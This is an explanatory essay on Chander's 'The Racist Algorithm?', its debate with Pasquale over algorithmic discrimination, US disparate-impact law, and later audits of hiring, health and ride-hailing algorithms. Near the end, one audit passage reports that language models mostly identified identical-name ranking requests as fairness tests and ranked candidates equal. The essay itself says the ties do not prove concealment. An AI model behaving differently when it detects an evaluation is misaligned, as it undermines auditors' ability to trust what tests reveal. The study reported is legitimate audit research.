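# Anupam Chander's "The Racist Algorithm?": Its Argument and Its Reception in Legal Scholarship

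## Pasquale's case against secret algorithms and the law behind the debate

*The Racist Algorithm?*, by Anupam Chander, is a review essay about why computer systems discriminate and what regulators should do about it. It reviews *The Black Box Society* by Frank Pasquale, who was then a law professor at the University of Maryland. Chander was a law professor at the University of California, Davis, and his law school circulated the essay as a research paper in June 2016. The *Michigan Law Review* published it in April 2017 (volume 115, beginning at page 1023).

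Chander argues that algorithms discriminate mainly because they learn from and operate on an unequal world, and much less because someone has hidden prejudice in their code. He therefore wants regulators to examine the data going in and the results coming out, and he wants designers to take race and sex into account deliberately. He discloses on the first page that a Google Research Award supported related research, which is relevant because Google is one of Pasquale's main targets. In a prepublication abstract in UC Davis School of Law's *Article of the Day*, Chander wrote that he would "rebut" Pasquale's claim that algorithms will mask discrimination. The printed essay is milder, saying that Pasquale's framing "lends itself to a misdiagnosis" and granting that his view is more nuanced than the framing.

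### Pasquale's argument

Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), starts from an imbalance of knowledge. Companies record what people buy, read and search for, while those people learn almost nothing about what the companies do with the records. He compares the arrangement to a one-way mirror. His title plays on two meanings of "black box": the recorder in an aircraft, and a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see without being able to tell "how one becomes the other". In his account people live with both. Devices track them, and the algorithms that process the results stay out of sight. (An algorithm, here, is the step-by-step procedure by which software turns information into a score, a ranking or a decision.)

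Pasquale concentrates on reputation, search and finance. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never understand exactly how it was calculated. An analytics firm may rate a worker as "unreliable" and never tell her. In search, Pasquale asks why YouTube, which Google owns, so consistently beats other video sites in Google's own video results. Defenders attribute such rankings to a good-faith judgment of quality, while detractors see self-interest. Pasquale argues that no outsider can settle the matter while the method stays secret.

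Firms hide the code and data behind their algorithms. The law also imposes duties of confidentiality, and trade secret law in particular lets managers refuse to explain their methods. A firm that has to answer an investigator can still hide the relevant information in a mass of documents, for instance by delivering 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the combined result "opacity" and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility". He considers it remediable because the public's failure to understand these systems results largely from choices that firms and lawmakers could change.

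Pasquale uses finance as a cautionary tale. Algorithmic methods were supposed to replace biased or self-serving intermediaries with sound rules, and he grants that they removed some inefficiencies. But he writes that they also built in "dubious old patterns of credit castes and corporate unaccountability", and that the mixture of complexity and secrecy contributed to the crisis of 2008. In the same passage, he uses the phrase "a patina of inevitability" to describe how unregulated financial secrecy makes avoidable features of the economy look natural. Chander reads the phrase more widely, as a warning that decisions look inevitable, and even fair, once a computer makes them. This reading is close to Pasquale's thinking elsewhere in the book, where he complains that managers present contestable value judgments as science, so that a worker's worth appears to follow from the data alone.

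Pasquale's strongest argument about discrimination concerns proof. Illicit aims may lie behind a decision to label someone a bad employment prospect or loan risk, but outsiders will usually never get the information they need to show it. He also argues against judging these systems simply by how well they work. Few drivers understand their engines, he observes, but they can tell whether the car gets them where they are going. Credit scores and search rankings are harder to check, because a rejected applicant sees one rejection and has nothing to compare it with. A bad model can also help produce the failures that its owners say it merely predicts, as when a low score makes credit more expensive and the added expense pushes the borrower into default.

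Chander quotes two images that Pasquale takes from Plato's *Republic*. In the first, insiders in the data industry wear a Ring of Gyges, which makes them invisible and so encourages bad behavior. In the second, everyone else sits in the cave, where prisoners watch shadows on a wall and know nothing of the people who cast them.

Pasquale's argument is more careful than this imagery suggests. He accepts that some secrecy is justified, since terrorists should not know exactly what security agents are looking for. He also says repeatedly that transparency is not enough, because a firm can comply with a disclosure rule while making its transactions too complicated for anyone to follow. In that case, he thinks regulators should limit the complexity. Chander acknowledges that Pasquale also asks how much a firm must reveal, to whom, and how fast.

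Pasquale blames data as well as code. He argues that nobody can correct faulty data or defective models while they remain hidden. One of his examples is a study in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that names associated with Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Pasquale writes that the advertising software may have learned this pattern from users' clicks without anyone programming it. It is difficult to know without the code and the data. He suggests that a company that ignores such results might be guilty of "algorithmic negligence".

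Pasquale's ultimate goal is an "intelligible society", and disclosure is a step towards it. He wants important decisions about finance and communication to become intelligible to independent reviewers soon, and part of a public record over the following decades. He also wants public alternatives to private search and finance companies. In a 2016 post for the LSE Media Policy Project, he proposed inspecting the data that go into algorithms and demanding "outputs that avoid disparate impacts". "Disparate impact" is a term from American civil rights law.

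### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The claimant has to prove a discriminatory intent or motive, and the secrecy Pasquale describes does the most harm here. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but burdens a protected group more heavily and lacks sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

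The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. The company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy and began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. It also added two aptitude tests for new employees in the better-paid departments on the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect.

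Neither requirement mentioned race, but census figures for 1960 showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school and only 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but ruled for the workers because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power had never properly studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas. But Chief Justice Burger also wrote that Title VII does not require an employer to hire anyone because of membership in a minority, and that it forbids discriminatory "preference for any group, minority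 or majority".

Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Supreme Court set out the resulting procedure in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), and the burden of proof moves back and forth between the parties:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer may defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
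3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. In *Ricci*, for example, 16 of 25 white candidates (64%) and 3 of 8 Black candidates (37.5%) passed an examination for promotion to fire captain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.59, so the rule flags the examination. The rule is crude with numbers this small. If four of the eight Black candidates had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78, still below the threshold, but with five it would have been 0.98. A flag only opens the inquiry, because the employer still has the defence in the second step.

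### *Ricci*, *Inclusive Communities* and affirmative action

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters two promotion examinations, one for captain and one for lieutenant. Of the 19 people whose scores made them eligible for immediate promotion, 17 were white and two were Hispanic. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city threw the results out, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment.

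The firefighters won by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that its good intentions did not change this. He held that an employer may reject results on racial grounds to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. This standard fell between the firefighters' position, that avoiding liability never justifies doing so, and the city's, that a good-faith fear of liability is enough. A statistical gap does not meet the standard by itself, since liability also depends on whether the test is job related and whether a better one is available. New Haven had little evidence that its test failed on either count. Its consultants had interviewed serving officers, ridden along with them on duty and drawn the written questions from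 sources that the department's chiefs had approved.

In *Ricci*, the Court did not decide whether the Constitution permits race-based action even where the evidence is strong. It said that employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The problem in New Haven was that the city changed course after candidates had studied, taken the test and formed expectations.

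Six years later the Court considered disparate impact in housing. A Texas agency used a formula to decide which low-income housing projects would get tax credits. A nonprofit organisation complained that the formula steered such housing into poorer areas and so perpetuated segregation, as Harvard Law School recounts in *Supreme Courts affirms disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act* (2015). The justices held, again by five to four in an opinion by Kennedy, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). But a racial disparity is not enough on its own, the Federalist Society notes in its summary, because the claimant must meet a "robust causality requirement". Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the Court had misread Title VII in *Griggs*.

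An institution risks a disparate-impact claim if it ignores a racial gap in its decisions, and a disparate-treatment claim if it closes the gap by sorting people by race. Chander notes in a footnote that *Ricci* had cast some doubt on disparate impact before the Court upheld it for housing. He also reports the Court's warning in the housing case that "racial quotas" would raise "serious constitutional concerns".

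Affirmative action is central to this tension. In popular use the phrase often means preferences in hiring or university admissions, but its legal and political meaning is wider. Chander cites a 1995 review for President Clinton that applied it to any effort to expand opportunity for women or minorities in which group membership is "a consideration". He himself uses it in the broadest sense, for practices that actively seek out and correct unequal opportunity. He also points to *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let an employer weigh applicants' sex because women were markedly underrepresented in traditionally segregated jobs. The employer could use statistics to show the imbalance. *Ricci* later made employers warier of acting on statistics, though the Court did not overrule *Johnson*.

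### Training data and proxies

In older software, a programmer writes each rule by hand. A machine-learning system derives its rule from past records, called training data. A lender might supply the files of thousands of former borrowers, each marked with whether the person repaid. The software looks for combinations of details that went with repayment, then scores new applicants by the pattern it found. That pattern can reflect race even if nobody wrote a rule about race. Likewise, if a company trains hiring software on the past choices of managers who preferred men, the software will tend to reproduce that preference, because being a man went with being chosen in the records.

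Deleting the columns for race and sex does not reliably solve this, because permitted information can act as a proxy for a protected trait. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a good indicator of race. Less obvious details can also serve as proxies when combined. Chander cites a study in which researchers used only the pages people had "liked" on Facebook to distinguish African American from white users, and were correct in 95% of cases.

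Proxies were in use before computers, and Duke Power's diploma requirement worked like one. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court pointed out that Black workers in North Carolina had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. The requirement carried that disadvantage over into who got which jobs at the power station.

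## Chander's case: biased data, visible outcomes and deliberate correction

Chander shares Pasquale's concern that decisions about credit, jobs and prison sentences are passing to computers, but he disagrees about where the discrimination will come from. He begins with evidence that people already discriminate. On page 1026 he cites an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names such as Emily received 50% more callbacks than applicants with names such as Lakisha. In another study he cites, an African American-sounding name hurt people writing to mortgage lenders about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. An algorithm could improve on these recruiters and lenders and still be biased.

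Chander also borrows the logic of disparate impact. If an algorithm's results are "systematically discriminatory", he writes on page 1025, "we know enough to seek to redesign the algorithm". Nobody has to be found at fault first, just as a disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. But such a claim covers only unjustified disparities, and Chander does not say whether "systematically discriminatory" has the same limit. His description of how to test an algorithm leaves the same question open.

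### Six reasons to doubt that prejudice is in the code

On pages 1028 to 1031, Chander explains why he does not expect algorithms to make discrimination worse through deliberate manipulation:

1. Much prejudice is unconscious, whereas programmers have to write down and document each step. A recruiter may guess from the name Lakisha that an applicant is Black and react without noticing. A programmer would have to tell the computer to make that guess.
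2. Programmers who want to discriminate have reason to fear exposure. Teams share and review code, and a hacker or a disgusted colleague could reveal it.
3. The US government has investigated most of the large internet platforms for matters such as deceptive practices and privacy failures, but this record does not show intentional race or sex discrimination.
4. Human decisions are harder still to inspect. Committees keep selective minutes, and "the ultimate black box is the human mind".
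5. People fall back on stereotypes when they lack information. An employer who cannot check criminal records may use race as a substitute, while software with a fuller picture of each applicant may not need to.
6. Institutions have turned to algorithms because they distrusted human judgment. Facebook replaced its news editors with software after critics accused it of favouring liberal views.

The arguments about documentation and exposure are strongest for rules that people write by hand. A machine-learning system can learn a link between names and callbacks without such a rule. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) detected a direct effect of sex or race on AI résumé scores in 49 of 80 tests where the résumés did not state the trait. The platforms' record is also weak evidence, because Pasquale's complaint is that secrecy keeps proof of discrimination from investigators.

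The comparison with human judgment is more persuasive. It is relevant to deciding whether to replace a recruiter with software, but it provides little evidence of how often the software discriminates.

### The sentencing guidelines

Chander's main example of rules replacing discretion is federal sentencing. Judges once had wide freedom to choose a sentence, and in 1976 Senator Edward Kennedy called the resulting disparities "a national scandal". In 1984 Congress created a commission to write guidelines, which now fill a manual of some 600 pages and base the sentence on features of the crime and the criminal.

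Chander reports mixed results (pp. 1032-33). Longer mandatory minimum sentences may have made things worse for Black and white defendants alike. For sentencing, the guidelines also counted one gram of crack cocaine, which was more popular among Black users, as much as 100 grams of powder cocaine, which was more popular among white users. The legal scholars Kate Stith and Steve Koh worried that minorities also lost out because judges could no longer properly consider their individual circumstances. Chander concedes that the overall effect on minorities may have been adverse.

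The crack rule supports Chander's view that openness does not prevent discrimination. Anyone could read the rule, and it did not mention race. But it fits less well with his emphasis on data, because the disparity came from a rule that people had written.

At a 1977 hearing, a lawyer and two law professors also warned Congress about proxies. They pointed out that the commission would have to consider offenders' education, family ties and employment, and said this could lead to inadvertent discrimination by race and income.

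### Viral discrimination

Chander's own diagnosis, set out on pages 1034 to 1039, is what he calls viral discrimination, in which a neutrally designed algorithm picks up discrimination from real-world data. A diagram on page 1036 shows two routes, through the training data and through the operating data, which is the information a system processes once it is in use. Google's autocomplete, for instance, suggests the rest of a query based on what other people have searched for. UN Women built an advertising campaign around the sexist suggestions it produced for phrases about women.

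Removing race and sex from the data may not block either route, because other data can still reveal them by acting as proxies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this "redundant encoding" in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They note that deleting a man's stated sexual preference from Facebook would almost surely not conceal it, because his friends' profiles can reveal it. A redundant encoding can be spread over months of online activity, and the company using the data may not know it exists.

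The 95% accuracy on race that Chander cites comes from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers. The volunteers also supplied demographic details, so the researchers could train the model to predict race. A lender instead trains its software to predict repayment. Clues to race help with that prediction only if race correlates with repayment in the records, which is why unequal records matter so much to Chander's argument.

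Discrimination can also create real differences that later appear in accurate data. Chander draws here on a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which employers use race to guess at something they cannot observe, such as productivity. Members of the disfavoured group then invest less in education because they do not expect employers to reward it, and the employers' guess comes true.

Chander's main real-world example is Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements. In the autumn of 2012, Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also placed advertisements. She focused on advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's 488 advertisements for names associated with Black people and 48% of its 638 for names associated with white people. The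 wording did not depend on whether the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name. Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule to the shares of advertisements without the word, which were 40% and 52%. Their ratio is 0.77, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Pasquale's suggestion that the software learned this pattern from users is plausible, because Google's system gradually favours whichever wording attracts the most clicks. Chander writes on page 1037 that the discrimination arises from the algorithms' "natural operation in the real world". Sweeney was less certain, and when she asked whether the advertiser, Google or society was to blame, she answered, "We do not yet know." Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name, but she had no independent confirmation. Her study is consistent with viral discrimination,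 but it does not establish the cause.

### The admissions example in numbers

Chander imagines a college that uses an algorithm to select students who will do well in the job market (p. 1038). If employers favour white graduates, the algorithm may favour applicants from mostly white postcodes or high schools.

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants have equal ability, and that employers hire 60% of such white graduates and 40% of such Black graduates. Postcode A is home to 90 of the white applicants and 10 of the Black applicants, and postcode B to the other 10 white and 90 Black applicants. The algorithm sees postcodes but not race, and past records lead it to these predictions of success:

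- Postcode A: (90 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.40) ÷ 100 = 58%
- Postcode B: (10 × 0.60 + 90 × 0.40) ÷ 100 = 42%

The college has 100 places, and all of them go to postcode A.

| Invented example | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted | 90 | 10 |
| Admission rate | 90% | 10% |

If the college published its rule, "admit applicants from postcode A", nobody would find race in it. But the problem is obvious in the table, where the Black admission rate is 0.11 of the white rate. The employers' own ratio was 0.67. The algorithm has made the inequality much larger because it decides every place by a moderate difference between two averages.

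A check on accuracy would not reveal a problem, because the algorithm does what the college asked of it. Of the 100 students admitted, 58 can expect a job, compared with 50 if the college had chosen at random from all the applicants.

### The choice of "relevant characteristics"

Chander proposes that regulators ask whether a group is getting statistically worse results, "given their relevant characteristics" (p. 1039). The qualification is reasonable, since a college may legitimately prefer better-prepared applicants, but it can also hide discrimination. If an auditor compares applicants of equal ability, the college admits 90% of one group and 10% of the other. If the auditor treats postcode as relevant and compares neighbours, the gap disappears, because the college admits everyone in postcode A and nobody in postcode B.

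Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this error "included-variable bias". They quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres on the *Griggs* case. A statistician who compared Black and white applicants with the same schooling would probably have found a smaller racial gap in hiring, even though the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself.

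They also examined 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. When they controlled for everything officers had recorded before deciding whether to frisk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.2 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had. When they controlled only for the estimated chance that the person was carrying a weapon, the odds were about twice as high. Officers often recorded details such as "furtive movements", and controlling for these hid much of the disparity because they were correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon.

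This second method would not solve the college's problem. A pedestrian either has a weapon or does not, but "success" in the job market reflects employers' preference for white graduates. An auditor who compared applicants with the same predicted success would again find no gap, since the college admits everyone at 58% and rejects everyone at 42%. Jung and colleagues include race when they estimate risk. Doing so here would put every white applicant at 60% and every Black applicant at 40%, so the auditor would have no white and Black applicants with the same predicted success to compare. The auditor needs a measure of ability that does not depend on whom employers chose.

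Chander offers little guidance on which characteristics count. The closest he comes is a footnote on page 1044 quoting *Johnson*, where the Supreme Court said that for jobs requiring special training, the right comparison is with people who have the relevant qualifications. Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as job-related and names and addresses as proxies, but they describe this as one possible sorting and the underlying question as normative. Their sorting would flag the postcode rule but might well miss Duke Power's diploma requirement, because it accepts education as a legitimate reason for a difference. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) observes of a related test that the mathematics cannot justify the choice of variables.

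Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the standard for deciding which people are similar, or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and that the standard would be public and open to revision. Chander's proposal needs something like this, because publishing inputs and outputs is not enough if the auditor can choose the controls privately.

### The limits of design transparency

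Chander lists six problems with disclosing how an algorithm works (p. 1040). People can game a published method, as Google says spammers would do with its search rankings. Disclosure may compromise trade secrets. People who understand a system may still have no choice about taking part in it. The code may be too complicated, or take too long, to understand. If the bias comes from the data, neutral-looking code may even help the company defend itself. Some systems now modify themselves, so even their engineers may not fully understand them.

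The point about neutral code matters because the college in the example could offer its published rule as proof of innocence. Some of the other objections also apply to Chander's alternative. Training data, like code, can be a trade secret, and a table of outcomes gives a rejected applicant no more choice than the code would.

Chander makes an exception, on pages 1033 and 1034, for government decisions subject to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A man facing six years in prison in Wisconsin had challenged his judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. He objected, among other things, that he could not contest the tool's validity while its method was secret. The state's supreme court allowed the use of COMPAS within narrow limits. Chander thinks trade secrecy does not justify a government's refusal to explain decisions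 that seriously affect people's lives, though he would allow some secrecy in cases such as airport screening. The exception makes sense because a defendant cannot learn from statistics about groups whether his own score is wrong.

### Algorithmic affirmative action

Chander's remedy, on pages 1040 to 1045, is to correct unequal results without first settling what caused them. He acknowledges that it is counterintuitive for designers to take race and sex into account to make outcomes fair. A neutral design, however, would pass on existing inequality. The remedy also requires records of these traits. Chander criticises a proposed California measure that would have stopped the state from collecting racial information, partly because minorities would have lost evidence needed to show police harassment. Likewise, the college could not produce its table of outcomes without knowing its applicants'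 race.

He gives several examples of what designers can do:

- **Withhold information.** Uber shows drivers a passenger's photograph and destination only after they accept the trip, and a cancellation counts against the driver. Some Black passengers reported that this made it easier to get a ride than hailing a taxi. Chander adds that racism may still affect drivers through passengers' ratings. He also mentions a company that left home addresses out of its hiring algorithm.
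- **Switch a function off.** Google stopped autocompleting "women should" and "men should".
- **Check the data.** Designers would look for discrimination in the training data and in the separate records they use to test the system, then review the results once it is in operation.
- **Bring in an outsider.** A company could give details of its inputs and outputs to an independent certifier, who would review whether the decisions are fair.

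None of these measures gives anyone a better score because of race. Uber and the hiring company made their systems less able to act on race, and their measures were affirmative in that someone had anticipated the problem. But in a footnote on page 1040, Chander also cites a measure that goes further, the "fair affirmative action" of Dwork and colleagues. It requires the people selected to match the demographics of the population, while treating similar individuals as similarly as possible. In the college example, each group would get 50 places. Dwork and colleagues warn that matching proportions is not enough, because a company could choose members of the minority at random instead of by qualification, and so give the whole group a bad track record.

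Chander's broad definition covers both approaches, although they require very different things of a designer. Sweeney's proposal falls somewhere between them. She suggested that Google measure the racial gap in an advertisement's delivery and lower the advertisement's ranking in the auction accordingly. This would work whether the advertiser or the public had caused the gap.

### How far Chander and Pasquale disagree

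Chander concedes in a parenthesis that Pasquale does not suggest "either rogue programmers or malign bosses" (p. 1028). Chander says only that someone might interpret the concern about manipulation that way, so his six reasons address a possible reading of *The Black Box Society* more than Pasquale's own position. He also acknowledges that Pasquale is sensitive to the problem of bad data, and quotes Pasquale's post for the LSE Media Policy Project on inspecting data and regulating results (p. 1045).

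The post goes further in the same direction. Pasquale wrote that he wanted to know which data sets went into a credit-scoring system, however complex it was, and that he did not want health data among them. He also wanted restrictions on disparate impacts to be "entrenched and expanded". The two scholars largely agree on inputs and outputs.

They differ more over explanations. Pasquale suggested that policymakers could deny some public privileges to a bank that could not explain its loan decisions to customers, including the data and algorithms it used. Chander argues for a right to review the algorithm only where government makes the decision. Unlike Pasquale, he makes race- and sex-conscious design the central remedy.

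Pasquale's book also covers conduct unrelated to race or sex. If Google favours YouTube in its video results, comparing outcomes for Black and white users will not reveal it.

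## Whether the data or the design causes the bias, and whether outcomes reveal it

Chander's diagnosis of viral discrimination depends on distinguishing neutral design from biased data. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim gives reasons to doubt that anyone can make that distinction. She builds on David Lehr and Paul Ohm, who complained that legal scholars write about algorithms as if they appeared fully formed.

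People make a long series of choices when they build a model. A company that wants software to "pick good employees" must first decide which outcome to predict, such as gross sales or years on the job. Each outcome, or target, favours different applicants. The company also chooses which records to learn from, how to treat missing or extreme values, which details about applicants to include, and what type of model to fit. Engineers then test the result, adjust it and often return to an earlier step. Kim accepts that data contain bias, but in her account they never determine a single model.

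Several models can be equally accurate overall yet make different predictions about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two lending models each make wrong predictions about 20 of 100 borrowers. If none of those borrowers are the same, the models' predictions differ for 40 people. One model's mistakes might fall mostly on Black borrowers and the other's evenly across racial groups, yet both would be 80% accurate. Kim notes that even drawing a different random sample of training data, or removing one person from the sample, can change some people's results.

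At the third step of a disparate-impact case, the claimant must point to an available, less harmful alternative. Multiplicity makes it more likely that one exists, but finding it is harder. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) put the search for an equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithm first among five problems that researchers could help investigators with.

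Chander's imagined college has the same difficulty. He treats employers' preference for white graduates as a problem in the data, but that preference affects applicants only because the college chose to predict job-market success. If the college had predicted graduation instead, the preference would not have directly affected its predictions.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, and to the later outcomes of the people it scored. Outside researchers rarely get all of this. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the academic hospital in the study, patients above the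 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

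The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so scores based on cost understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to mistrust and bias in patients' dealings with doctors.

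To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own records, leaving race out each time. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. However, the highest-risk group accounted for a smaller share of all costs when the model predicted flare-ups, 12.1% compared with 16.5%.

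This result supports both Chander and Kim. As Chander would expect, the bias arose without anyone writing prejudice into the code, the inequality began in the world, and a comparison by race exposed it. In Kim's favour, the cost records were accurate, and the mistake was people's decision, when designing the system, to treat cost as a measure of illness. The experiment also favours Kim on the narrower question of whether data and design are separable, since the records stayed the same while the Black share nearly doubled. Yet the choice of target would have done little harm if spending had matched need.

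The case also complicates Chander's reliance on outcomes. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have passed the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. The doctors' involvement did little to close it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band, a difference that chance could easily explain.

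### Names on résumés

Later evidence also bears on two of Chander's claims. One is that software would be unlikely to infer race from a name such as Lakisha. Large language models, however, learn from text that already links names with groups. Researchers test these models by changing only the name on a résumé.

The audits differ on who benefits. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington found that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never preferred Black men's names to white men's. In a 2025 experiment they summarise in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, Jiafu An and colleagues found that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

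Some of the disagreement may reflect the age of the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. No later model significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names.

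| Model | Release | White callback rate minus Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

The four-fifths rule could miss gaps of this size. If GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted 50% of white-named candidates, it would have accepted about 47.9% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.96. An employer could pass this standard check even if its software treated some applicants differently because of their names.

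*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to choose between two candidates or declare a tie. The models did not reliably declare ties between equally qualified candidates, and some favoured Black and women candidates in occupations such as software engineering. They also made mistakes that had nothing to do with race. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96% of the time, and many of the other models did worse.

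In the newest audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not meet the threshold for significance. In rankings of four, being listed first improved the result by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect on the same measure.

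They also found a problem with the audits. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were concealing a preference. But an auditor who relied on such an obvious test would learn little about how the software ranks real applicants, whose qualifications differ.

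Chander was too confident about names, since in several of these audits a name changed the decision although nobody had told the model to infer race. Viral discrimination does not explain the pattern well, because biased text should put Black names at a disadvantage, but many newer models show no gap or favour Black names. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, and Gao and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. If they are right, developers' choices can reverse a bias that began in the data. These audits mostly used general-purpose models with short instructions, so they are weaker evidence about the products that a particular employer buys.

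### Cancelled rides

Chander also claimed that Uber's delay in showing drivers the passenger's photograph made discrimination harder. Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021), in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, sent passengers on nearly 1,000 rides in Boston under names that sounded Black or white. Uber drivers, who saw the name after accepting the ride, cancelled about twice as often when the name sounded Black.

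Lyft drivers saw the passenger's name before accepting a request, and the name had no effect on Lyft cancellations. Those drivers may still have discriminated, because a driver who disliked a name could decline the request, which would not count as a cancellation. Each company's design determined when drivers could discriminate and which statistic would show it.

Uber's delay therefore moved some discrimination to a later step without ending it. It may still have limited the harm, because the extra cancellations in Boston did not lead to measurably longer waits. But the researchers' 2016 working paper reported that Black passengers in Seattle waited up to 35% longer. Chander was comparing Uber with taxis, however, and a gap in cancellations does not refute that comparison.

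### What an investigator needs to see

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that an investigator can find discrimination without reading the code. They distinguish the "trainer", which learns from past records, from the "screener" it produces, which scores new applicants. Nobody can tell from the screener's code alone what it will do, but an investigator can run it, change one detail about an applicant and see whether the score changes. She could not rely on a recruiter to tell her whether the same change would affect his decision.

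The investigator can also examine the training data and the target, then ask whether a gap comes from the target, the available inputs, the scoring rule or an inequality outside the process. This would have found the problem with the health algorithm, which was its target.

Kleinberg and colleagues share Chander's optimism, but their method requires more than the transparency of inputs and outputs he proposes. A table of results by race would not let anyone test the screener or see what it was trained to predict. They want the law to require companies to keep every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their proposal gives investigators access to the design without requiring anyone to publish it, so it is closer to Pasquale's position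 than their argument about code suggests.

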